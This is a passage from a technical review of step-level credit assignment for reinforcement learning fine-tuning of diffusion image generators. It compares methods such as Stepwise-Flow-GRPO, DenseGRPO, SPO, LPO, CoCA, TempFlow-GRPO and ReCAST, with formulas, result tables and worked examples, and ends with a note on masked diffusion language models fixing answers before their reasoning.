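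Savani and colleagues' method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, sharpens the prediction by following the flow's deterministic equation from each intermediate state to a finished image in five substeps. It scores that image and credits each step with the change in score. A ten-step trajectory needs 50 extra substeps, but the completions can run in parallel because they don't depend on one another. Savani and colleagues report that fewer than four substeps give noisy estimates that weaken training, although they found little difference when they compared two, five and eight substeps.

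On 256 prompts, early steps changed the estimated score much more than late ones. Savani and colleagues therefore rescale the gains using one mean and one standard deviation for all the steps and images in a group, so that large early gains stay large. When they rescaled each step separately, small, noisy differences at late steps counted as much as the early ones, and training was slower but eventually reached a similar score.

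With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster than Flow-GRPO on every reward model tested and reached a higher final reward in three of four settings. It needed a third to a half as many training rounds to reach a given reward. Each round took longer (24.4 seconds of generation instead of 13.7 with PickScore), so it cut total time by 20 to 40 percent. The two methods differed less in final quality than in speed. After training on PickScore with guidance, a sampler setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt, the Stepwise-Flow-GRPO model scored 0.71 on GenEval, against 0.68 for Flow-GRPO and 0.63 before training. Without guidance, both methods scored 0.60.

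In a longer run with GenEval itself as the reward, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO reached 0.87 after 400 hours of computation. Savani and colleagues compare this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, but Liu and colleagues reported 0.95 for Flow-GRPO after full training, so the run doesn't show that step gains raise the highest score that training can reach. The evidence on stability is more interesting because training on step gains continued to improve in two settings where equal credit diverged, one with a reward from a large vision-language model and the other a text-rendering task.

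*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference in scores but completes each image with all the remaining deterministic steps. It compares each gain only with other gains at the same step. When trained on PickScore, the model reached 24.64, against 23.31 for Flow-GRPO. It also did slightly better on GenEval (0.97 against 0.95) and text rendering (0.95 against 0.92), where there was little room to improve.

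Part of this comes from a second change, in which Deng and colleagues adjust how much noise the sampler adds at each step. They found that at the usual noise level, nearly every trajectory lost score at one of the last steps, and they argue that training lacks positive examples at that step. The rescaling weakens that explanation, because it subtracts the group's average and so gives the least harmful move positive credit anyway. DenseGRPO still beat Flow-GRPO at the usual noise level, so step-level credit seems to help by itself.

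In another experiment, they credited each step with the score of the state it led to, without subtracting the score of the state before. This also beat Flow-GRPO. By the averaging argument in the previous section, subtracting the earlier score changes only the noise in the update. Much of the benefit of both rules may therefore come from ignoring the random events of later steps, which equal credit counts.

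Assigning credit more precisely did not remove the problem of a flawed score. After training on PickScore, DenseGRPO improved several other preference measures but scored 4.06 on a separate measure of image quality, compared with 4.22 for Flow-GRPO. After training on GenEval, it scored 3.83 on the same measure, compared with 4.01 for Flow-GRPO. Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking on some tasks.

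### Averaging over many completions

Completing an image once from each state is convenient, but the definition of value calls for an average. The direct estimate runs the random sampler $M$ times from $x_t$ and averages the scores:

$$\hat{V}(x_t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r\big(x_0^{(m)}\big).$$

This estimate is right on average for any reward model, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of $M$, the number of completions per state. But running ten completions from each of the nine states between the start and finish of a ten-step trajectory takes 450 extra runs of the network. If scores from the same state have a standard deviation of 0.2, those ten completions leave a typical error of about 0.06 in each value and 0.09 in each gain. That is accurate enough to measure the large gains in the example above, but not the small gains common at late steps.

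A cheaper option is to complete each trajectory once and train a second network on many pairs of intermediate states and final scores. The network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(V_\phi(x_t) - r(x_0)\big)^2\big],$$

and the best prediction under squared error is the average score given the state, which is exactly $V(x_t)$. Each state in the data has only one outcome, but the network can pool the outcomes of similar states. *VARD* (2025) and *Score as Action* (2025) both learn values from completed trajectories in this way. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* trains a similar network that reads the noisy state directly, so nobody has to turn early states into images before scoring them.

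This approach requires a second model that must be updated as the generator changes. Training the generator changes the results that follow from a given state, so old outcomes become misleading. Deng and colleagues say they avoid such a network because it requires extra training and is difficult to reuse for another task.

*VARD* calls its value function a process reward model, a term from language model research for a model that scores individual steps. The term can mislead here because the network is trained on final judgments, so its score at each step predicts how the trajectory will turn out. It has no separate information about whether the step itself was good.

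### Scorers trained on noisy images

Another group of methods trains reward models to pick the better of two noisy, half-finished images. In all three of the main examples, the labels come from people who compared finished images, even though the scores look more like process judgments than those of the methods above.

Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO), introduced in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), uses a "step-aware preference model" trained on more than 580,000 labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of human choices between generated images. Training adds the same amount of noise to both images in a pair and keeps the original label, on the assumption that the noise doesn't change which image is preferred. The preference model starts from PickScore and takes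 the step number as an extra input. It predicts the clean image in one step, then scores that prediction. Unlike the original PickScore, it has been trained on these blurry predictions.

SPO then samples four candidates for the next state from the same current state. The scorer picks the best and the worst, and the generator trains on that pair with the DPO loss. One of the four, chosen at random, becomes the starting point for the next step. When Liang and colleagues always continued from the best candidate instead, training lowered the model's PickScore from 20.53 to 17.87, whereas training with the random choice raised it to 21.43.

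On the larger model SDXL, SPO raised a predicted beauty score from 5.95 to 6.36, while Diffusion-DPO, which copies the final label to every noise level, reached 6.02. Ten people compared the two methods' images for 300 prompts and chose SPO's as more visually appealing 58 percent of the time. SPO followed prompts less well than Diffusion-DPO, scoring 55.2 percent on GenEval against 59.6, though both improved on the 53.4 percent measured before training. Liang and colleagues expected a result like this, because candidates from the same state differ mostly in detail and SPO skips the noisiest quarter of the process. When they included the noisiest steps, performance fell below its level before training.

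Latent Preference Optimization (LPO), from *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), builds its scorer out of a diffusion model, which has already learned to read noisy states. The labels again come from finished images in Pick-a-Pic, but LPO does not assume that they still hold once noise is added. If an image won for its fine detail despite matching the prompt less well, heavy noise may hide the detail but leave the mismatch visible. In over 70 percent of the pairs, the preferred image scored lower on either beauty or agreement with the prompt.

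LPO therefore keeps only pairs in which the preferred image scores at least as well as the other on two measures of how well an image matches its text, and not much worse on beauty. About a third of the original 511,840 pairs pass this filter. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. GenEval is in percent, and training time is in hours on one A100 processor, including the time to train the scorer.

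| Training method | PickScore | Beauty | GenEval | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.56 | 5.47 | 42.6 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.99 | 5.60 | 43.8 | 240 |
| SPO | 21.22 | 5.93 | 40.5 | 80 |
| LPO | 21.69 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 23 |

LPO also gets useful signals from the steps that SPO has to skip. Training on only the earliest, noisiest quarter of the steps gave a GenEval score of 48.3, almost the same as training on all of them, while training on only the least noisy quarter gave 40.1. This fits the view that early steps settle an image's layout. It also suggests that SPO's trouble with those steps comes from its scorer and not from a lack of useful information in them.

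Besides removing bad labels, the filter gives whoever sets it a large influence over which of people's original choices the generator learns to satisfy. A stricter version, which also required the preferred image to win on beauty, raised the beauty score to 6.39 but left GenEval at 45.8.

The largest scorer of this kind is the diffusion-based reward model that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *DRM*. They started with most of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on 1.4 million pairs of finished images from three preference datasets, adding random amounts of noise to the images but keeping the original labels. The model's accuracy at picking the image people had preferred was 74.0 percent without noise, 73.0 percent halfway through the noise schedule, and 65.1 percent at three quarters, where guessing would give 50 percent. The scorer is therefore least reliable at the early,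 high-noise steps, where accurate scores would matter most because those steps do so much to determine the image.

Zhang and colleagues use the scorer in an algorithm called Step-GRPO. At each step it samples six candidates from one state, scores them, and compares each with the average of the six:

$$\hat{A}^{\,i}_t = \frac{s(x^i_{t-1}) - \text{mean}_j\, s(x^j_{t-1})}{\text{std}_j\, s(x^j_{t-1})}.$$

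If $s$ were the true value, the average over many candidates would be the value of the state they came from, and the top line would be the step gain. Sampling candidates from a shared state therefore gives the "before" score without estimating it separately.

With equal credit, the new scorer raised Stable Diffusion's HPSv3 preference score from 8.95 to 10.07. Step-GRPO raised it to 10.28 and reached a given reward in about 3.5 times less computing time. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new scorer, and step-level credit mainly made training faster. The HPSv3 figures may overstate the new scorer's benefit, because it was trained partly on the dataset used to build HPSv3. On ImageReward, the two credit rules were close, at 1.14 and 1.17.

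Training on noisy copies teaches these scorers to predict which of the original images people preferred, given only the noisy versions. This does not require the preference order to stay the same after noise is added. A noisy state could have come from many images, some better than others, and the scorer learns the average outcome. Its score therefore resembles a value, but it averages over the images in a dataset rather than those the current generator would produce. People judged only the original images, not the noisy states. If they like images for the wrong reasons, the scorer will prefer noisy states that tend to lead to such images.

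### Blurry averages and repaired mistakes

Scoring the predicted final output swaps two operations. The value is the average of the scores of possible images, whereas a one-step prediction gives the score of their average:

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r(x_0) \mid x_t\,] \quad \text{but} \quad \hat{V}(x_t) = r\big(\mathbb{E}[\,x_0 \mid x_t\,]\big).$$

The predicted image's score equals the expected score of the final image if the score is a linear function of the image, but judgments of beauty or correctness are not linear. *Score as Action* acknowledges that substituting one for the other is generally invalid. It uses the predicted image's score only as a starting point and adds a learned correction.

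Suppose the prompt asks for a woman in a coat, and an early state is equally likely to lead to a red coat or a blue one. Either would score 0.9, so the state's value is 0.9. The average of the two images has a blurry purple coat and might score 0.6. If the next step makes the coat red, the value stays at 0.9, but the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the method credits the step with a gain of 0.3. Comparing trajectories within a group removes some of this error, since the others also settle on a colour at some point, but those that settle early can still look better than they are.

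Deterministic completion avoids the purple coat by producing a sharp image, but it can misestimate how much a step helped. Suppose the prompt specifies red, so a red coat scores 0.9 and a blue one only 0.1. The undecided state has a value of 0.5, but a single completion yields either 0.9 or 0.1. A tiny change in the state may switch the completed coat from blue to red and produce an estimated gain of 0.8, even though the chance of a red coat hardly changed.

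*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* defends treating a single deterministic completion as an average over the random sampler's possible outcomes, because the two samplers produce the same distribution of states at every noise level. The distributions match across all trajectories, but this does not imply that they match for the trajectories that pass through a particular state. From that state, the random sampler can reach many images, while the deterministic sampler can reach only one.

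The late-step losses that Deng and colleagues found suggest the same gap. Exact gains average zero, so nearly all trajectories could lose value at the same step only if a few gained a great deal. The losses probably occur because the deterministic completions score higher than the random sampler's own results. Savani and colleagues found that with few steps the random sampler leaves visible noise in the image, which would lower its scores. When they replaced it with a cleaner sampler, both equal credit and step gains worked better.

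Two experiments suggest that these errors can cancel the benefit of step-level credit. When Deng and colleagues used a single substep, training did worse than with equal credit. Results improved with two substeps and again with all the remaining ones, although 20 rounds of training then took 19 hours of computation instead of 11. When Liang and colleagues replaced their step-aware scorer with the original PickScore, which had learned only from clean images, the model scored 20.28 after training, slightly lower than before.

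*PIRF* (2025) reports similar trouble outside art and photography. It compares the score of the predicted output with the score of the actual output for 800 simulations of fluid moving through porous material, and the gap remains large even in late steps. Scores that check physical equations may be especially sensitive to small errors, so the result may not carry over to judgments of pictures. Single-step rewards can still work, since *iGRPO* bases its training on them, using a single-step mapping instead of full trajectories.

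The choice of estimator can change which steps training rewards. Suppose a step gives a dog the wrong colour, later steps always correct it, and the finished image scores 0.9 whether or not the mistake occurs. The expected final score is 0.9 before the mistake, after it, and after the repair, so the true gain is zero for both the mistake and the repair. But a one-step prediction of the final image made just after the mistake may show the wrong colour and score 0.5. The estimated gains are then −0.4 for the mistake and +0.4 for the repair.

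| Credit rule | Mistake | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit, if the group's average is 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| True step gain | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in a one-step prediction | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Savani and colleagues present the penalty for corrected errors as an advantage of step gains, but in this case the penalty exists only because the predicted outcome is wrong. A better estimate, such as a full deterministic completion, would include the correction, so the mistake would receive little or no penalty. Better estimates of value therefore make the method less sensitive to errors that don't affect the final output.

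If the early colour is just a rough stage on the way to a good picture, penalising it discourages something harmless and perhaps useful. The penalty is welcome if someone cares about the intermediate state for its own sake, but it applies only if the error is visible in a blurry prediction. In the earlier trajectory with values of 0.50, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90, by contrast, the first step lowered the true value. This means that the generator usually fails to recover from that step, so even an accurate estimate would discourage it.

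### Credit for effects that appear later

A step can also help without immediately improving the predicted image. For example, an early step might clear a space where a later step puts a second animal. The early step's gain in exact value includes this benefit, because the exact value averages over everything the generator might do next. But if the value is estimated mostly from how the image looks now, the estimate reflects the benefit only when the animal appears, and a later step gets the credit.

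The proof in the previous section makes the error easy to locate. Using $g_t$ again for the change in the weights that makes step $t$ more likely, training on a step's own estimated gain gives on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\hat{V}(x_{t-1}) - \hat{V}(x_t)\big)\,g_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{V}(x_{t-1})\,g_t\big],$$

where the correct update has $V$ in place of $\hat{V}$. The method therefore goes wrong wherever the estimate and the true value disagree about which next state is better. Adding all later estimated gains to the step's credit repairs this:

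$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(\hat{V}(x_{s-1}) - \hat{V}(x_s)\big) = r(x_0) - \hat{V}(x_t).$$

Only the estimate for the state before the step remains. Subtracting it does not affect the average update, however wrong the estimate is, and the theorem on reward shaping generalises this point. But the result is equal credit with a different baseline, so the noise from later steps returns. In the three-step example, the first step gets 0.90 − 0.50 = +0.40, so training again reinforces the bad move. A designer who relies on rough estimates has to choose between short-sighted and noisy credit.

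Savani and colleagues justify the short-sighted choice by analogy with submodular optimisation, which deals with problems that have diminishing returns. In the classic version, a greedy method chooses a fixed number of items one at a time, always taking the one that adds most to the total. If adding an item never lowers the total, and each item adds less when more have already been chosen, this method reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible total. Savani and colleagues cite later work by Branislav Kveton and others that extends the idea to learned policies.

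The argument applies here only if image scores behave in the same way, meaning that no step lowers the score and no improvement is worth more because of what an earlier step prepared. The score curves that Savani and colleagues publish go down as well as up, so the first condition fails for their estimates. They did not check the second condition, but they offer the shrinking gains as a sign that something like it holds. This is weak support, because average gains can shrink even when some early steps make later improvements possible. Even if both conditions held, the argument would guarantee only a good fraction of the best result.

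The experiments are more reassuring than the theory. Giving each step partial credit for later gains, with the weight reduced by 5 percent for every step of delay, brought no significant improvement. Either delayed effects are small in this setting, or including them added enough noise to cancel out the benefit.

An earlier method, from *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), changes the goal by also rewarding good intermediate images. It is meant for generators that people may stop after one to four steps. It scores the predicted image at each step and credits the step with a discounted sum of the current and later scores. Because these are scores and not gains, the intermediate ones do not cancel. If two trajectories end in equally good images, the one that looked good sooner earns more. This makes sense if users may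 stop early, and early predictions are also more accurate in such models. For a generator that always runs to the end, the method would reward looking good early, which the final judgment does not measure.

TurningPoint-GRPO (TP-GRPO), the method introduced in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, adds later effects only at selected steps. It estimates scores by deterministic completion and normally credits each step with its own gain. It makes an exception for turning points, where the score had been moving against the trajectory's overall direction and a step reverses it. The final score must also lie on the same side, so that a reversal upward counts only if the image ends up better than it stood before the step. A turning point receives the whole later change,

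$$r^{\text{agg}}_t = r(x_0) - \hat{V}(x_t).$$

In the three-step example, the score falls and then rises, so the second step is a turning point. Its credit increases from +0.40 to 0.90 − 0.30 = +0.60, while the first step keeps −0.20 and the third keeps +0.20. The credits add up to 0.60, more than the total improvement of 0.40, because the second and third steps' credits both include the last gain. Likewise, a step that turns an improving trajectory into a lasting decline receives negative credit for the whole decline.

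This lets TP-GRPO reward a corrective step for what follows it without also rewarding the mistake it corrects. But the averaging argument no longer applies, because the method decides which steps get the larger credit after seeing how the trajectory ended. An ordinary step can count as a turning point because later steps happened to go well. A stricter version of the method accepts a turning point only if the later change is larger than the step's own gain, which also makes large credits more likely to depend on later luck.

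When trained on PickScore, the two versions of TP-GRPO scored 24.73 and 24.67, against 24.02 for Flow-GRPO. On GenEval, all three scored about 0.97. Without the penalty for drift, TP-GRPO took around 700 training rounds to match what Flow-GRPO reached after 2,300, and it stayed ahead when both were given the same amount of time. The main comparison introduces step gains and turning points together, so the contribution of the delayed credit can't be separated out. The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret, because Flow-GRPO's score differed by as much between two papers that used the same base model and nearly the same settings. It scored 23.31 in the comparison by Deng and colleagues and 24.02 in this one.

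## Crediting a step by its timing or its resemblance to the final output

Step gains depend on an estimate of where each intermediate state will lead, and a poor estimate can make training worse than if every step got equal credit. Several rules that need less computation divide the final judgment among the steps without estimating values during training. Some base a step's credit on how far it moved towards the finished image, and others only on when it took place.

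### Movement towards the finished image

Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Step-level Reward for Free in RL-based T2I Diffusion Model Fine-tuning*, score only the finished image, then look back over the trajectory to see how quickly it came to resemble that image. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A step's weight is its share of the total rise in similarity:

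$$s_t = \frac{\langle x_t, x_0\rangle}{\|x_t\|\,\|x_0\|}, \qquad w_t = \frac{s_{t-1}-s_t}{\sum_k (s_{k-1}-s_k)}, \qquad \hat{A}_t = w_t\,A.$$

The states are latents, the compressed arrays of numbers that Stable Diffusion denoises before turning the last one into pixels. Comparing them requires no extra network runs. The method, called CoCA, averages the similarity over blocks of five steps to reduce fluctuations, then rescales the credits within each prompt's group.

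Liao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on four reward models. The table gives the scores on prompts left out of training. TDPO is a rival method that trains a second network to assess individual steps.

| Training method | Beauty | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.63 | 0.53 | 21.67 | 27.69 |
| DDPO (equal credit) | 6.83 | 1.01 | 21.81 | 28.44 |
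| TDPO | 7.27 | 0.94 | 21.96 | 28.61 |
| CoCA | 7.41 | 1.32 | 22.27 | 29.15 |

CoCA also needed 50 to 80 percent as many reward evaluations as the next best method. Dividing the reward evenly among the steps did about as well as DDPO, so CoCA's benefit came from the weights and not from dividing the reward. The experiments used one random seed.

*Learning to Credit the Right Steps* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same weights but counts any fall in similarity as zero. The team trained FLUX on three reward models at once. The step weights alone raised its HPS-v2.1 score from 0.299 to 0.310, compared with 0.302 for DanceGRPO. The score on ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose from 1.10 to 1.26, while DanceGRPO lowered it to 1.02. DanceGRPO scored higher on predicted beauty, with 6.89 against 6.33. The full method also adjusts the mix of rewards for each image. On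 the video generator Wan2.2, it raised the total score on VBench, a benchmark for video quality, from 81.3 to 82.0, while DanceGRPO made almost no difference.

### A trajectory that settles early on a bad image

Suppose a prompt asks for two dogs, and the first of three steps commits the image to only one dog. The finished image scores 0.2 in a group that averages 0.5, so its advantage before rescaling is −0.3.

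| Step | Value of the state | Similarity to the finished image | Step gain | Resemblance credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on one dog | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0 → 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.18 |
| Improves the dog's shape | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.09 |
| Smooths the background | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 1.0 | 0 | −0.03 |

The rule penalises the right step most, but it also penalises the second step, which improved the image, three times as heavily as the third, which made no difference. The weights measure how much of the final picture each step put in place, and the sign of the credit comes entirely from the final score. If a later step had unexpectedly added the second dog and the image had scored 0.9, the first step would probably still account for most of the resemblance, so training would give it most of the positive credit.

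Equal credit makes similar mistakes in single trajectories, and they average out. This also happens with unequal weights if they are fixed in advance. With $g_t$ again as the change in the weights of the network that makes step $t$ more likely,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,w_t\,r\,g_t\,] = w_t\,\mathbb{E}[\,r\,g_t\,],$$

so a fixed schedule changes how fast the network learns from each step but not what it learns there. Resemblance weights depend on the finished image, so they cannot move outside the average. A draw that jumps straight to a good result earns more than an equally valuable draw that gets there gradually. Liao and colleagues do observe that CoCA tends to change the overall structure of images rapidly, and they warn that it may produce over-saturated and over-sharpened pictures.

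They also offer a proof, based on the reward-shaping theorem, that their rule leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem applies when the added reward is the change in a quantity that depends only on the current state. The quantity in their proof includes the score of the finished image, which an intermediate state does not determine, so the theorem does not apply.

In practice the weights may vary little between trajectories. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers, and in so many dimensions random noise is almost exactly unrelated to any picture. If intermediate states resemble the mixtures of image and noise used to train flow models, and the two are about equally strong, the similarity is close to

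$$s(t) \approx \frac{1-t}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}}$$

whatever the picture shows. Over four equal steps, this curve rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.71, 0.95 and 1, so the steps receive about 32, 39, 24 and 5 percent of the credit. To this extent, resemblance credit is a timing rule that gives little weight to the last steps.

Some of CoCA's results fit this explanation. Replacing cosine similarity with ordinary distance barely changed the beauty score on the training prompts (from 7.58 to 7.53). Averaging over blocks of five steps, which removes detail about individual steps, gave a higher ImageReward score than using each step's own change (1.69 against 1.58).

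Li and colleagues offer evidence that similarity to the final output tracks improvement. They decoded and scored the intermediate states of 511 trajectories, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the rise in score and the rise in similarity. Over 16 steps, the two curves peaked less than one step apart on average. But removing noise makes a picture both score better and look more like its finished version, so a shared trend over time could produce this correlation. Comparing different trajectories at the same step would be more informative. The score of a decoded noisy state also ignores what later steps would do, so it does not measure the state's value. Neither group tested its weights against a fixed schedule with the same average shape, so it is unclear whether measuring resemblance adds anything to knowing the step number.

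### More weight for early steps

In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) weighted steps explicitly by their timing. To see which steps matter, they made the sampler random at one step and deterministic at all others, so that any difference in score between images with the same starting noise came from that step. Across 200 prompts, PickScore varied most when the randomness came in the first three steps and hardly at all when it came near the end.

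Flow-GRPO's update has the opposite emphasis. He and colleagues work out the gradient for its sampler and find that each step's effect on the network includes the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-t)\,\Delta t}{t}},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. For steps of equal length, this is nine times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. Late steps add little noise, so a small change in the network's prediction greatly changes the probability of the draw. Equal credit therefore allows late steps, which barely affect the score, to make large and mostly random changes to the network.

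TempFlow-GRPO multiplies each step's credit by the amount of noise the sampler adds there, $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, and rescales these weights to average one. Because $\sigma_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, the weight times the step's unweighted influence is a constant times $\Delta t$, so steps of equal length have equal influence. The weights mainly cancel an existing tilt towards late steps, although on their own they appear to favour early steps strongly.

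After 1,200 training rounds, accuracy on GenEval was 0.92 with this weighting and 0.82 without it. Confining the randomness to one step added about five points, and comparing only images with the same starting noise added two. The full method reached 0.97 after 3,800 rounds, when Flow-GRPO was at 0.88. Flow-GRPO nearly caught up later, so part of the difference was in how fast each method learned. On PickScore, the final improvement over Flow-GRPO was only about 1.7 percent.

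Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models*, go further and train only the first half of the steps. They reason that randomness in the early steps produces a wider range of images and largely determines how generation proceeds, while training the later steps brings little improvement. Their method, Granular-GRPO, also makes one step random at a time. It finishes each candidate deterministically at several step sizes, because the step size affects fine detail and can change which candidate the reward model scores highest. It then adds up each candidate's advantages across the step sizes, which favours candidates that do well at all of them.

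Skipping half the steps saves computation, but it may limit the final result, as training only the earliest steps did with DanceGRPO.

### A case for the middle steps

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*, recommend the middle of the process instead. Their method resembles Diffusion-DPO, but it measures errors in the predicted final output instead of the predicted noise. With $e^w_t$ and $e^l_t$ as the trained model's squared error minus the reference model's for the preferred and rejected images, the loss at step $t$ is

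$$-\log S\big(\beta\,(e^l_t - e^w_t + R_t)\big),$$

where $R_t$ is a running correction for the noisier steps before $t$.

When the quantity inside $S$ is large and positive, the loss is already close to zero and further improvement hardly changes it. Shi and colleagues argue that this happens at both ends of the process. The correction accumulates and becomes large near the finished image. Near pure noise, a small error in the predicted noise becomes a large error in the predicted image. The middle steps therefore have most of the influence on training.

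This emphasis can only develop as training proceeds. At the first update, the trained and reference models are identical, so the quantity inside $S$ is zero at every step and the loss is not yet flat at any of them. The noisiest steps therefore have the largest gradients, because their errors are magnified.

On the larger model SDXL, the method raised the HPS score from 2.803 to 2.831, while equal weighting raised it to 2.806 and a discounted rule that favours early steps lowered it to 2.742. The evidence for the middle steps themselves comes from a smaller test with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training on steps 200 to 700 out of 1,000 raised a text-matching score from 0.320 to 0.332, and training on all the steps raised it to 0.331. The middle half was therefore enough to match training on all the steps, but Shi and colleagues do not report the same test for the noisiest half or the cleanest half.

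Some of the apparent conflict between these three groups' advice arises because each schedule corrects a different starting point. Equal credit in Flow-GRPO gives late steps too much influence, so a correction towards early steps may end up fairly balanced. Shi and colleagues start from a preference loss that involves no sampling, so the amount of random noise a sampler adds does not affect it.

Step numbers also correspond to different noise levels in different models. On Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, steps 700 to 200 have about the same ratio of image to noise as $t = 0.77$ to $t = 0.36$ in a flow model. The first half of an evenly spaced flow trajectory runs from $t = 1$ to $t = 0.5$, so this "early" range overlaps considerably with Stable Diffusion's "middle" range.

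The experiments also differ in how they judge the final output. Noise weighting helped most on GenEval, which mainly tests properties that early steps determine. Preference scores also respond to detail and texture. None of these experiments compares early and middle schedules with the same model, training method and reward, so they cannot establish which steps deserve the most credit in general. The best schedule may well depend on what the final judgment measures.

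### A separate schedule for each reward

Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, build on that possibility. Developers often train on several rewards at once and give reward $i$ a fixed share $\lambda_i$ of the total. ReCAST keeps these shares but lets each reward count more at some steps than at others. It fills a matrix $W$ with one row per reward and one column per step, and uses the combined reward

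$$r_t = \sum_i T\,W_{i,t}\,r_i, \qquad \sum_t W_{i,t} = \lambda_i, \qquad \sum_i W_{i,t} = \frac{1}{T}.$$

The row totals preserve the developer's priorities, and the column totals give every step the same overall weight.

To fill the matrix, Chen and colleagues ask how well a reward can distinguish between noisy states at each step. They measure this with a Rényi divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The comparison is between the states that the current generator produces and a version of that distribution weighted towards high-scoring images. In the form they use for training, it simplifies to

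$$D_{i,t} = \log\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}[V_i(x_t)]}{\mathbb{E}[r_i]^2}\right), \qquad \Delta D_{i,t} = D_{i,t-1} - D_{i,t},$$

where $V_i(x_t)$ is the value of a state under reward $i$. In pure noise the divergence is zero, because no state is more promising than another. It grows as some states become better prospects than others. The discriminability gain $\Delta D_{i,t}$ is large at steps where a reward's step gains tend to be large, whether positive or negative.

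ReCAST therefore relies on estimated values, but only once, before training. Chen and colleagues take good images from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5, and add noise to match each step. The model they want to train then finishes each noisy image 16 times. If the average score falls sharply between two noise levels, the reward has a large gain at that step. This gain is a substitute for the exact quantity, which would require images weighted by each reward separately. When they started from the model's own images, the curves were too jagged to use, even with 16 times as many completions. Images from a second strong generator gave similar curves.

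The last stage turns the gains into weights. ReCAST divides each reward's gains by their average, raises $e$ to the power of each result, and alternately rescales the rows and columns until each has its required total. For example, a layout reward might have gains of 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3 over three steps after the division by the average, and a detail reward 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. If the two rewards have equal shares, the method divides each step's weight between them as follows:

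| Reward | Early step | Middle step | Late step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 82% | 44% | 24% | 150% |
| Detail | 18% | 56% | 76% | 150% |

Suppose an image's layout scores one point above average and its detail scores one point below. With fixed weights of 50 percent, the two scores cancel out and no step receives any credit. With ReCAST's weights, the early, middle and late steps receive credits of +0.64, −0.12 and −0.52, so training reinforces the early step and discourages the late one.

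Chen and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with four rewards, three of them fixed and the fourth either text rendering or GenEval. In each of these two settings, they ran five sets of shares with three random seeds each, for 15 paired comparisons against fixed weights. The first row of the table combines the training rewards, and the other rows give scores from judges not used in training.

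| Measure | Text: fixed | Text: ReCAST | Wins | GenEval: fixed | GenEval: ReCAST | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | 2.867 | 2.920 | 11/15 | 2.881 | 2.878 | 7/15 |
| ImageReward | 1.422 | 1.482 | 13/15 | 1.198 | 1.289 | 9/15 |
| Beauty | 5.486 | 5.578 | 12/15 | 5.864 | 5.968 | 10/15 |
| HPSv3 | 12.74 | 13.14 | 11/15 | 8.02 | 8.58 | 10/15 |
| UnifiedReward-2 | 3.154 | 3.176 | 11/15 | 2.671 | 2.705 | 9/15 |

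The text-rendering results favour ReCAST fairly consistently, and a language model comparing pairs of these images preferred ReCAST's 57 percent of the time. With GenEval, the two methods tied on the training rewards. The judges' preference for ReCAST is weak evidence, because a fair coin would produce at least nine wins in 15 about 30 percent of the time. Most of the average difference in ImageReward came from one set of shares, where fixed weighting gave very uneven results across seeds. ReCAST reduced the harm that GenEval training did to general image quality, but the HPSv3 score still fell below its value of 9.19 before training.

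The measured schedules are less distinct than those in the example. In the text-rendering setting, the gains for all four rewards peaked at steps 15 to 17 of 25, counting from the finished image, which is slightly noisier than the midpoint. The model also changes after the measurement. By the end of one training run, the total gain across the four rewards had fallen to 3 percent of its original value, so the schedule may no longer have suited the model. Even an up-to-date schedule uses the same weights for every image, so an early step that ruins the layout is weighted the same as one that gets it right, and only the scores of the finished images distinguish them.

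## Language models that fill in text out of order

An image sampler can revise the whole picture at every step, but most masked diffusion language models never change a token once they have filled it in. Later steps can therefore compensate for an early mistake but cannot correct it.

These models can fix tokens in a different order from the one in which people read them. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded when each token became permanent while three such models solved mathematics problems. One was LLaDA-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model also used in most of the training experiments below. In 73.9 percent of its responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the final answer became permanent before at least half of the reasoning that appears above it. The answer typically became permanent 23 percent of the way through generation, and the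 middle reasoning token at 50 percent.

In these runs, LLaDA could fill in any position at any time. The training experiments below mostly fill in the text from left to right in blocks of 32 tokens, with a free order only inside each block. This makes the model less likely to settle on an answer early in long responses, but not in short ones.

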